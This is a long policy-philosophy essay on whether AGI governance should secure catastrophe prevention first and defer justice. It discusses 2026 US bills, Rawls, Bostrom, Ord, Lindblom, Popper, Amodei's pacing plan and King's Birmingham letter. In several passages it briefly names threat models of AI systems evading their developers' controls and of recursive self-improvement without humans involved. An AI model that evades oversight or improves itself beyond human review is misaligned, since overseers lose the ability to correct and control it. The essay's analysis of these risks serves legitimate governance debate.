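# Pragmatism and idealism in AGI governance: can protecting some things first lead to justice later?

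## The choice between securing some things first and reforming the whole

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Much of the argument about how to govern it is about what to do first. A government can pass a narrow law now that is meant only to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help or a system escaping its developer's control. Or it can hold out for a broader package that also settles who owns these systems, what becomes of the workers they replace, what rights people have against automated decisions, and what share of the gains goes to poorer countries. The narrow law will probably pass sooner, but it leaves these other questions open, and the broader package may never pass.

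The United States Congress faced something like this choice in 2026. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, classroom curriculum, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that it would also have required companies to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

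The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Those developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

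One narrower proposal is a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic was pitching to lawmakers in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could not use this power against a company that used AI to dismiss ten thousand people unfairly, however great the damage.

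Other people want those claims dealt with now. In September, Californian unions urged their governor to sign nine bills on AI in the workplace, one of which would stop "non-humans" from firing or disciplining workers. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* quotes a former head of the state's employment department, who saw no significant effect of AI on Californian jobs so far. The union leaders answered that they did not want to wait until job losses began.

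The American case only roughly fits the choice that opened this section. Going by the subjects reported, even the 269-page draft had nothing on ownership or poorer countries, so someone who wants to reform the whole system would call it narrow too. The narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a protection, but as introduced it would also stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive. A legislator deciding whether to pass the narrow law first therefore also has to consider what it would stop states from doing in the meantime.

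### The terms

Governance covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that determine who may build AGI, on what conditions, and who benefits. The bills before Congress use the term AGI inconsistently or not at all. One that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would permanently ban "superintelligence", which they define to include systems that "match" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN. That definition would also cover AGI.

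Partial prioritisation means first securing some goods, or some people's protection, while knowingly leaving other claims for later. A lawmaker who never thought about poorer countries has overlooked them, which is a different failing from deciding that they must wait.

Systemic justice is fairness in the basic institutions that distribute power, rights, risks and gains, as opposed to fairness in single decisions. A hiring program may treat every applicant even-handedly, but systemic justice also depends on who owns the program, who can challenge it and who keeps the money it saves. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argued that the subject of justice is what he called the basic structure of society, meaning the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, taken together as one scheme. He started there because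 these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone has earned or deserved anything. He mostly considered a single society and left relations between states aside, so applying his definition to poorer countries' share of the gains from AGI extends it further than he did in that book.

In this debate, "pragmatism" and "idealism" name political attitudes. A pragmatist takes the improvement on offer, while an idealist measures it against what justice requires and may refuse it. These attitudes are distinct from the philosophical pragmatism of Charles Peirce and William James, which ties the meaning of ideas to their practical consequences, and from the idealism of Berkeley and Hegel, on which reality is in some sense mental. The meaning of "pragmatism" varies even within AI policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) call for regulation grounded in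 pragmatism, which they contrast with dogmatic certainty about where AI is heading. A pragmatist in their sense could still refuse every half-measure on labour rights.

### Three claims that travel together

The case for the narrow law combines three claims that are often presented as one: that we can't have everything, that we should therefore get what is vital, and that the rest will follow. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

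The case for securing some things first rests on three claims. The first is that some trade-off is unavoidable, which is a claim about political facts. Committee time, public attention and goodwill between parties are limited, so pressing for everything at once has a downside. The second is that a particular good, usually human survival, should come first. This is a judgement about value and urgency, and people who accept the trade-off can still rank the goods differently, as the Californian unions would. The third is that the other goods will follow, which is a forecast about what legislators, companies and voters will do years from now, and neither of the first two claims is evidence for it.

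A senator might believe that Congress will pass at most one serious AI law in the next ten years. She thinks preventing a biological attack matters most, so she votes for a narrow law to do that. She fully accepts the trade-off, yet she can consistently doubt that Congress will turn to labour, ownership or poorer countries later. The shortage of chances to pass laws, which forces her to choose, is itself a reason for doubt, since whatever kept the broader package from passing this year may well still block it next time.

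Because she doubts whether the other reforms will follow, she may be asking workers to go without them rather than just wait, and she needs a reason good enough to justify that. She may have one. A critic who shows that postponed reforms usually fail to arrive hasn't shown that the narrow law was a mistake, because it might be worth having on its own.

Politicians seldom distinguish between trade-offs, rankings and forecasts, and they often leave one out. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune denied that there was a trade-off between safety and speed, saying that Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was negotiating on the same bill, ranked some risks above others when she spoke of oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". Both remarks appear in Ya Libnan's *US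 senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and neither includes a forecast of what Congress would do afterwards for workers or civil rights.

### Rawls on ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have an older version of the problem. Ideal theory, in Rawls's sense, studies what a fully just society would be if people complied with its principles and conditions were favourable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives fairly modest examples of favourable conditions, such as citizens who are not too hungry to reason morally and states that are not struggling with famine or collapse. Non-ideal theory drops both assumptions and studies what to do under injustice, non-compliance and bad conditions.

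An ideal theory of AGI would describe a fair division of control and gains if every laboratory and state followed the rules. A non-ideal theory would start from companies that are racing each other, governments that may cheat, and a legislature with a few working weeks left in the year.

Rawls said that the non-ideal problems are the urgent ones, but he put ideal theory first because he thought nothing else could give a systematic grasp of them. Without a picture of the just society, he reasoned, a reformer cannot tell which departures from it are the worst. His theory also supports securing some things before others. He put his principles in what he called lexical order, so the claims of basic liberty must be met before the principle governing social and economic inequalities applies. He thought this ranking also shows which injustices to remove first when they cannot all be removed at once.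 He even accepted that a society might have to forgo part of some political liberties and opportunities, if that was needed to reach a condition in which everyone could enjoy all the basic liberties in full.

But Rawls accepted the restriction only if the course of change would eventually end the circumstances that justify it. Permission to postpone the rest therefore depends on something close to a forecast that it will follow. In his example, city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree to enslave them instead. Rawls thought this defensible as an advance on the old custom, given that every citizen runs the same risk of capture, the servitude is not hereditary, and the cities will presumably move on in time to exchanging prisoners. He was emphatic that none of this excuses hereditary slavery.

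Early in the same book, Rawls states a looser test: an injustice is tolerable only when it is necessary to avoid an even greater one. He doesn't mention a second stage there. Someone who wants to secure survival first can quote this test, while someone who distrusts postponement can quote the condition about where the change is heading. In both passages Rawls was writing about justice and liberty in general, not about machines.

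Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* gives no systematic account of how a society should move towards his ideal. *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice*, a paper on how societies in poor conditions should do so, finds little more in his work than a suggestion that policies be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. A law requiring audits of frontier models might pass all three tests, and so might a law on workplace surveillance, but the tests do not settle which should come first.

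Philosophers use "ideal" and "non-ideal" for several contrasts. *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) distinguishes three: full and partial compliance; utopian and realistic theories, which differ over how many facts about people and power to take as given; and theories of the end-state and theories of the transition. All three appear in arguments about AGI. The political realists Valentini describes, who put peace, security and order ahead of justice, sound much like people who would put survival first. But the dispute over what to do first mainly concerns the contrast between end-state and transition.

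In a well-known objection to Rawls, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can judge one arrangement more just than another without knowing what perfect justice looks like, just as they can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of the tallest on Earth. The philosopher A. John Simmons accepted this but replied that which of two lesser peaks is higher matters conclusively only if both lie on feasible routes to the highest one. By Sen's reasoning, a legislator considering the FRONTIER Act can conclude that a country is better with outside audits than without them, and vote accordingly. By Simmons's, she also has to ask whether the audits leave a feasible route to full justice. Valentini, drawing on Ingrid Robeyns, adds that a small gain in justice now is probably not worth making if it prevents a greater one later.

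### How much changes, and what guides the change

People sometimes confuse this distinction with the one between incremental and structural reform. Incremental reform makes limited changes within existing institutions, while structural reform changes who holds power or the basic rules of the institutions themselves. Pragmatists often, though not always, want incremental reform, and idealists structural reform. For example, a duty to report safety incidents is a small, practical measure, while worldwide public ownership of AGI would be a very large change inspired by a picture of a just world.

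The size of a reform does not show whether its supporters are pragmatists or idealists. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a company's AI development would give a public official, rather than the company, the final decision on a dangerous project. That is a structural change, though a limited one, and the argument for it is thoroughly practical. The Californian proposal to bar machines from firing workers would leave employers, courts and ownership unchanged, yet it can rest on an uncompromising view of what people are owed at work. A pragmatist may well support sweeping reform if they think nothing smaller would work.

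### The positions, and the timing

On the safety-first view, preventing catastrophe comes first and wider reform follows. The best-known version is the philosopher Toby Ord's three-phase plan for humanity, which starts with safety. On the justice-first view, AGI governance is acceptable only if institutions are fair, and making them fair must not be postponed. Supporters of non-reformist reform take a middle position and welcome a limited first step if it shifts power in a way that makes larger reform easier.

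The safety-first and justice-first views only partly match the usual camps in AI politics. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms to marginalised communities, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development accelerated. The two institutes' texts come close to the safety-first and justice-first views respectively. Andreessen opposes regulation, so his position falls outside the dispute over what should come first.

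The question has become pressing because American voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan may now advance a rewritten FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects the new majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as frontier safety, under a president who has suggested that he would sign no new AI rules. There is also a danger of lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically irreversible, if AGI arrives before Congress returns to the issues it leaves out.

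## The case for securing the essentials first

A legislator can make two arguments for passing a narrow law now and returning to the rest later. The first is that nobody can fix anything else if humanity does not survive. The second is that limited measures are the only ones likely to pass and to work. People often make both arguments together, but the two rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the other.

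### The argument from survival

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future, would end every other project, including justice, and nobody could undo it.
2. People can correct most injustices later, as long as they survive and keep the power to do so.
3. AGI could cause such a catastrophe, and what governments and companies do now affects how likely that is.
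4. Time and political goodwill that go to other reforms now leave less for preventing catastrophe.

So preventing catastrophe should come first, even if other reforms have to wait.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this conclusion its best-known form in a rule he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His main reason is how much humanity could lose. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That allows at least 10^16 future lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation, a benefit that a better labour law could hardly match.

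The four premises do not depend on numbers of this kind. About eight billion people are alive now, and for most readers, preventing a catastrophe that would kill them is reason enough to secure the essentials first. The large numbers matter because they bring Maxipok closer to an absolute ranking, in which no gain in justice could make up for even a tiny increase in risk. But Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

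An "OK" outcome, in Bostrom's sense, is one that avoids existential catastrophe. He and Toby Ord would both count a permanent global tyranny as such a catastrophe because, like extinction, it would destroy humanity's potential. Someone who follows Maxipok therefore has a strong reason to oppose an AGI dictatorship, even one that keeps everybody alive. But suppose a few thousand shareholders permanently own nearly everything, and everyone else lives comfortably on what they hand out. That could well be OK in Bostrom's sense, in which case Maxipok gives no reason to prefer a fairer world. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi have made a similar complaint against the rule.

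In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a plan for humanity in three phases. The first is to reach existential security, a state in which the risk of humanity losing its future is low and stays low. The second is what he calls the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries on this before making major irreversible changes. In the third phase, humanity sets about achieving its potential. The first phase includes both escape from immediate danger and lasting safeguards against later dangers, and Ord expects the safeguards to need major changes in norms and institutions. A bill such as the FRONTIER Act would be a small part of this phase.

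"Stays low" is an important condition, because small risks add up. If the risk of existential catastrophe were 1% in every century, humanity would last for 100 more centuries on average. Its chance of getting through the next ten would be 0.99^10, or 90.4%, and its chance of getting through a hundred would be about 37%. Ord supposes instead that the risk is 1% in the first century and then falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

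(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.9046,

or about 90.5%. It may seem odd that endless multiplication by numbers below one doesn't end at zero. The reason is that the risks themselves add up to a limited total: 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10%. The chance of a catastrophe ever happening cannot exceed the sum of the chances in each century, so the chance of surviving must be at least 90%. It is slightly higher because the simple sum counts the later risks in full even where an earlier catastrophe has already happened. On these figures humanity is about as safe over its whole future as it would be over ten centuries at a steady 1%.

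The result depends heavily on the starting point. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, with AI as the largest part. If the risk starts at one in six and declines at the same rate, the chance of surviving indefinitely is only about 17%, which is a good argument for reducing the present risk quickly. The rate of decline also matters. If the first-century risk is 1% and falls by only a twentieth each century, the chance is about 82%.

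However, keeping the risk falling for centuries requires institutions that people continue to support. We can't tell from Ord's arithmetic whether people would keep supporting very unfair institutions. If people whom AGI had left with nothing would be inclined to sabotage the safeguards, some degree of fairness belongs in the first phase.

### The argument from feasibility

The other argument would hold even if AGI posed no threat to survival.

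1. Nobody knows enough to design good institutions for AGI all at once.
2. People can see what a limited measure does and correct it, whereas the faults of a sweeping change are harder to trace and to undo.
3. People who disagree about what a just society looks like can often agree on a particular measure.

So a series of limited measures will probably get further than a complete plan, even towards the plan's own goals.

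The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He contrasted two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, an official ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem, because nobody has the information or the time, and citizens disagree about how to rank the values. In the "branch" method, the official compares a few policies that differ only a little from the present one, chooses one, watches what happens and repeats the process. She already knows roughly what the present policy does, so she only has to predict what difference the change would make.

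Lindblom also thought that agreement was easier to reach this way. In his example, liberals and conservatives in Congress both voted to extend old-age insurance without having to settle their disagreements. The liberals wanted a stronger welfare state, while the conservatives hoped the extension would weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar position in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he defended "piecemeal social engineering" against the utopian kind. Piecemeal reformers fight the most urgent evils and do not need a blueprint of the ideal society, a point Amartya Sen later developed. They change one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts. If they get it wrong, the damage is limited and they can tell what caused it. A utopian reformer changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change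 did the harm, and needs power so concentrated that criticism becomes dangerous. Popper also accused the idealists of postponing reform. He argued that reformers can use the piecemeal method at any moment, while people who hold out for a complete reconstruction can wait indefinitely for better conditions.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, applies much the same thinking to the new Congress. By his count, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably possible. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he expects to be pretty hard. So he would begin with measures that both parties already like, some of which might win the votes of 70, 80 or even 90 senators.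 For example, Congress could require companies to stop the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before training more powerful models. A senator who worries about China and one who worries about losing control of AI could both vote for that, as with the pensions.

In a well-known 1964 objection to Lindblom, the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that small steps are enough only if present policies are already fairly satisfactory, and if the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same from one step to the next. AGI would make those conditions much harder to meet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. A legislature that slow might get through one or two steps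 of Lindblom's method while the technology changed completely.

A further difficulty is that trial and error works only when people survive the error, and an existential catastrophe is by definition an error that nobody can correct. The arguments from survival and feasibility can therefore support different policies. Someone concerned with survival may want a drastic measure that has to be right first time, such as the permanent ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed, while someone concerned with feasibility may want a modest law on workplace surveillance, which does nothing for survival. Popper's advice to tackle the most urgent evil does not settle which policy to choose, because the Californian unions could say that they are already following it.

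A partial answer is that small failures can warn of large ones. A duty to report safety incidents would let officials learn from a case where a model evaded its controls without doing much harm, and tighten the rules before a worse one happens. This seems to me the best reason to think the two arguments support the same first laws, but it holds only if the warnings come early enough and somebody acts on them.

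### Pragmatism in AI ethics

A third defence of limited measures comes from the ethics of AI systems already in use. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, place what they call sociotechnical pragmatism between two extremes. Sociotechnical dogmatism is the belief that better technology will solve society's problems and that slowing it down is a mistake. Sociotechnical scepticism is the view that AI's risks are unacceptable and that it harms disadvantaged people. They present both as simplified narratives that few people hold in full.

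Watson and colleagues think each view is partly right. Machine learning has helped to develop vaccines, so refusing to use it would mean giving up benefits, but it has also done harm. Their most striking example is a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans and in which earlier researchers had found racial bias. Simulations suggested that removing the disparity would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illnesses. They object that the strong sceptic's blanket condemnation leaves no way to compare policies, or to improve an imperfect situation with incomplete information. A hospital can correct its algorithm now, for example, before anyone settles who should own the health system.

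But their pragmatism includes fairness among its goals rather than leaving justice until after safety. They call for experiments with structural reform as well as with the design of the technology, and for ways for people to get redress. Their pragmatism gives general support to acting under uncertainty, but little support to postponing structural reform.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

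In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) combines concerns about survival and feasibility in one proposal. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and the host government would set the safety rules while promising not to seize the companies.

In his main example, an American "AGI Corp" sells shares to the public, sovereign wealth funds and even rival states, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Different classes of share might carry one, ten or a thousand votes. The US government could still block an unsafe product, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met certain standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. To make that promise believable, the company could put data centres abroad and build them to run only while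 enough foreign governments kept sending signed messages.

He gives three reasons for the model. First, the law of property and companies is old and well tested, so it may hold up better under pressure than something invented for AGI. Second, wide ownership gives powerful people and rival states a stake in the company's success, which leaves them less reason to seize it, sabotage it or race against it. Third, the model could start at once because it is already close to the current situation. The situation has moved closer to the model since he wrote, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* called the biggest initial offering in history.

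Bostrom accepts that some other arrangements look fairer, such as an AGI project run by the United Nations, but he doubts that the people who now hold power and money would agree to one. Negotiating the treaties could take years, and the resulting body would be untested and would have to keep secrets while employing staff from nearly 200 countries. He would still favour ideal cooperation wherever it was possible, but thinks it prudent to prepare a second-best option. When someone points out that people in poor countries would have very little influence in his model, he asks what the realistic alternative is. If the United States nationalised the project, the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere would own no share of it.

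He quantifies the comparison using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans owned AGI in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership, and taxes on profits would spread the gains further.

I would not put much weight on that gap, since both figures are near the top of the scale. The lower figure is also for shares in general. Ownership of the relevant AI companies could be much more concentrated until their shares change hands, because founders, staff and early investors hold much of a young AI company. Votes could be even more concentrated, because in Bostrom's example only founders and other key parties get the thousand-vote shares.

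Critics object that the model would let the founders and early investors of AGI companies keep enormous fortunes, and perhaps lasting influence over the future. Some believe that these people made a catastrophe more likely by starting the race, and that the model would therefore reward them for endangering everyone else. A defender can answer that they invested under the existing rules and that it would be wrong to confiscate their gains afterwards. A government could also add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars, without abandoning the model.

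That is only a partial answer. Bostrom wants it to be as hard as possible, legally and practically, for any government to take over the company, because investors would otherwise have no reason to trust the arrangement. The features that make his model acceptable to the powerful today would also make it hard to reform. A later government could still levy ordinary taxes, but if it decided that justice required public ownership, it would face treaties, foreign shareholders and data centres that other countries could switch off.

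### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Amodei's proposal is closer to the bills before Congress. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before they trained it, used it internally or released it, and publicly disclose serious incidents. The government, or outsiders it approved, would test and audit the models and could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly as much access as employees. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities could halt any model that fell short.

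The waiting period, the most unusual of these, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and training, the improved system does the same, and people are no longer involved. A wait gives human researchers time to study each model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would require by law. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The Business Times quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

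Unlike the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the plan would leave states free to pass stricter safety rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pausing from pacing a little differently. He thinks a pause risks halting progress only to resume it later from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing the speed, faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't cope. He adds that nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice.

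The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the case against a pause weak. The worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause by America alone, so he wants Amodei to say whether a pause by every relevant country would be desirable. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or that Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't. I think the first criticism is right as far as it goes. Infeasibility is a reason not to rely on a pause, but not a reason to reject one that became possible, and Bostrom keeps the better option open in the same way. Casar responded to the essay by calling again for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

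David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, attacked the plan from the opposite direction. He called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

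He also complained about scope, saying that Anthropic's lobbyists were pressing for rules that would start at 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying that a start-up that merely adapted a freely available model of that size would then presumably bear the full burden.

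This is a serious objection to a threshold of 10^25, but Congress could address it by raising the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's is already ten times higher. A higher threshold would exempt more models, though, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

In September Sacks had made a different argument, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that he is partly right. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place, and Amodei answers that only a law can bind everyone. The duopoly also looks less secure than it did in September. OhmyNews mentions assessments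 that Google's new Gemini 4 outperforms Claude and ChatGPT in coding and other areas. OhmyNews takes their finding as a sign that Amodei wants to hold back a rival, but it is equally a reason why two companies could not set the pace at the frontier by themselves.

Amodei's motives don't determine whether the rules are good. But the charge of regulatory capture still matters, because if a safety law drove out smaller competitors, it would help decide who owned AGI. When Congress later took up the question of ownership, the winners would already be established and able to lobby.

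### Where the arguments need justice to follow

A safety law can be worth passing even if nothing else improves, so the survival argument depends on a prediction about justice only when someone uses it to tell workers or poorer countries to wait. In that case, there has to be a fair chance that people will correct injustices later, not just a possibility.

Ord supports the idea that justice can come later by appealing to the Long Reflection, a period after the danger has passed. He expected the pursuit of justice to continue during it, and he wanted humanity to be confident of its general direction before taking any step that might lock in the future. This is a sensible instruction to whoever holds power then, but it is no evidence that they would follow it, and they would have the most to lose from an open discussion of who should hold power. Bostrom's maxipok rule offers less support because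 it aims only for an OK outcome. Anyone who relies on it also has to assume either that OK outcomes tend to become just or that the differences between them are fairly small.

The feasibility argument depends on the forecast from the start, because it claims that a series of small steps gets further than a grand plan, and that claim fails if the series ends after one step. Lindblom defended the claim in a second article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), by pointing out that small changes in quick succession can transform a society faster than rare large ones. But he also separated ordinary policy questions from issues he called grand, among them the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations. He thought democratic debate on the grand issues was weak, partly because business had so much influence over it. These issues are very close to the concerns of systemic justice.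 Popper's method relied on citizens who could criticise their rulers and remove them, so it would continue after the first step only if AGI left citizens able to do that.

Wiblin notes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, and he expects the range of measures that both parties can support to keep growing. That makes a second safety law more likely after the first, but it has little bearing on whether a law on ownership would follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think that delay makes the wider task harder. They compare it with the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today, but such rules would leave out problems of market power and surveillance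 that Congress has neglected for decades. They want Congress to start addressing those problems now.

None of Amodei's five principles concerns jobs, ownership or how the gains are divided, and they include no promise of a second stage. But his plan leaves state laws and liability in place, so it would at least close off fewer later reforms than a plan that overrode them.

Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes that by the end of that period people will see more clearly what they need and will have superintelligent advisers to guide further reforms. Good advice would help rulers who wanted to be fair, but it would not give other rulers a reason to become fair. He also considers the possibility that AGI makes its owners so rich that sharing costs them almost nothing. If one mildly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone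 alive could have ten solar systems. Bostrom does not rely on this, noting that philanthropists may behave differently after such a transformation and that many people want to have more than others, however much they already have. Even if the owner did share, the recipients would depend on the owner's goodwill and would have no say in the institutions that had made one person so rich.

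## The case that postponed justice may never come

In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, published a statement calling the city's civil rights protests "unwise and untimely". Martin Luther King Jr., who was in the city jail for leading a march, replied in *Letter From a Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963) that the protesters had already tried waiting. The previous September the city's merchants had promised to remove the humiliating racial signs from their shops, and the local movement had agreed to stop all demonstrations. A few signs were taken down briefly and then put back, and the rest stayed up. King wrote that Black Americans had heard the word "Wait" for years and that it had almost always meant "Never".

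People who ask workers or poorer countries to let AI safety go first are asking for similar trust, often without even making a promise. King's letter contains most of an argument against postponement, though he did not set out a general theory of it.

1. While reform waits, the people who benefit from the present arrangement stay in charge of it, and they seldom give up their advantages unless somebody makes them.
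2. Winning the first measure uses up much of the pressure that could have made them.
3. The people who agreed to wait have no claim that they can enforce.
4. Nobody makes good the harm they suffer in the meantime.

So waiting will often turn out to mean going without.

The merchants could put the signs back because they still owned the shops. King expected little better from the new mayor, Albert Boutwell. He thought Boutwell was gentler than his rival but still a segregationist who would need pushing. Like the merchants, a company that passes its first safety audit still owns its models, and it has money to lobby with.

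The claim about pressure is less secure. In Birmingham, the merchants got the quiet they wanted as soon as the demonstrations stopped, so they had little reason to do more. Similarly, senators who voted for a safety law because they feared a biological attack could have no particular reason to help the workers later. But a victory can also encourage a movement. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and, after further protests, the Voting Rights Act a year later.

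The Birmingham movement could not sue the merchants for breaking their promise to remove segregation signs from their stores. A law with a fixed date for its second stage would be more reliable than such a promise, though a legislature can move the date, as the European Union did with its rules for high-risk AI.

Delay harms people even if the reform does arrive. King described telling his six-year-old daughter that she could not go to an amusement park because it was closed to black children. Opening the park when she was twenty would not have given her those years back. A court can sometimes award back pay to a worker unfairly dismissed by a computer program, but usually only if the dismissal was unlawful at the time.

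AGI could make the argument stronger. King's movement planned its campaign for Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas, because it expected a boycott to follow and the merchants needed black customers. Strikes work similarly, because employers need workers. If AGI let its owners do without most people's labour, and perhaps eventually without their spending, those who had agreed to wait would lose bargaining power every year.

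King accepted some postponement. His own movement put off its campaign until after the mayoral election in March, and then until after the run-off, so that nobody could use the demonstrations to confuse the issue. It also wanted Eugene "Bull" Connor, the official in charge of the police, to lose. The protesters chose these delays for their own purposes and knew when they would end. King objected to the white moderate who thought he could set the timetable for someone else's freedom. By that standard, the Californian unions could reasonably decide to support a frontier safety bill first and press for their own bills in the spring. King's objection would apply if a senator made that decision for them and named no date.

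### What Rawls would not trade

King's argument is largely a forecast, so someone might answer it with a better forecast. Rawls objects to some trade-offs no matter how likely later reform is.

Rawls's lexical order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose that in one society everyone has full political rights and an income of 50, while in another some people have fewer rights but everyone has an income of 500. Rawls ranks the first society higher, and would do so even if everyone in the second had an income of 5,000.

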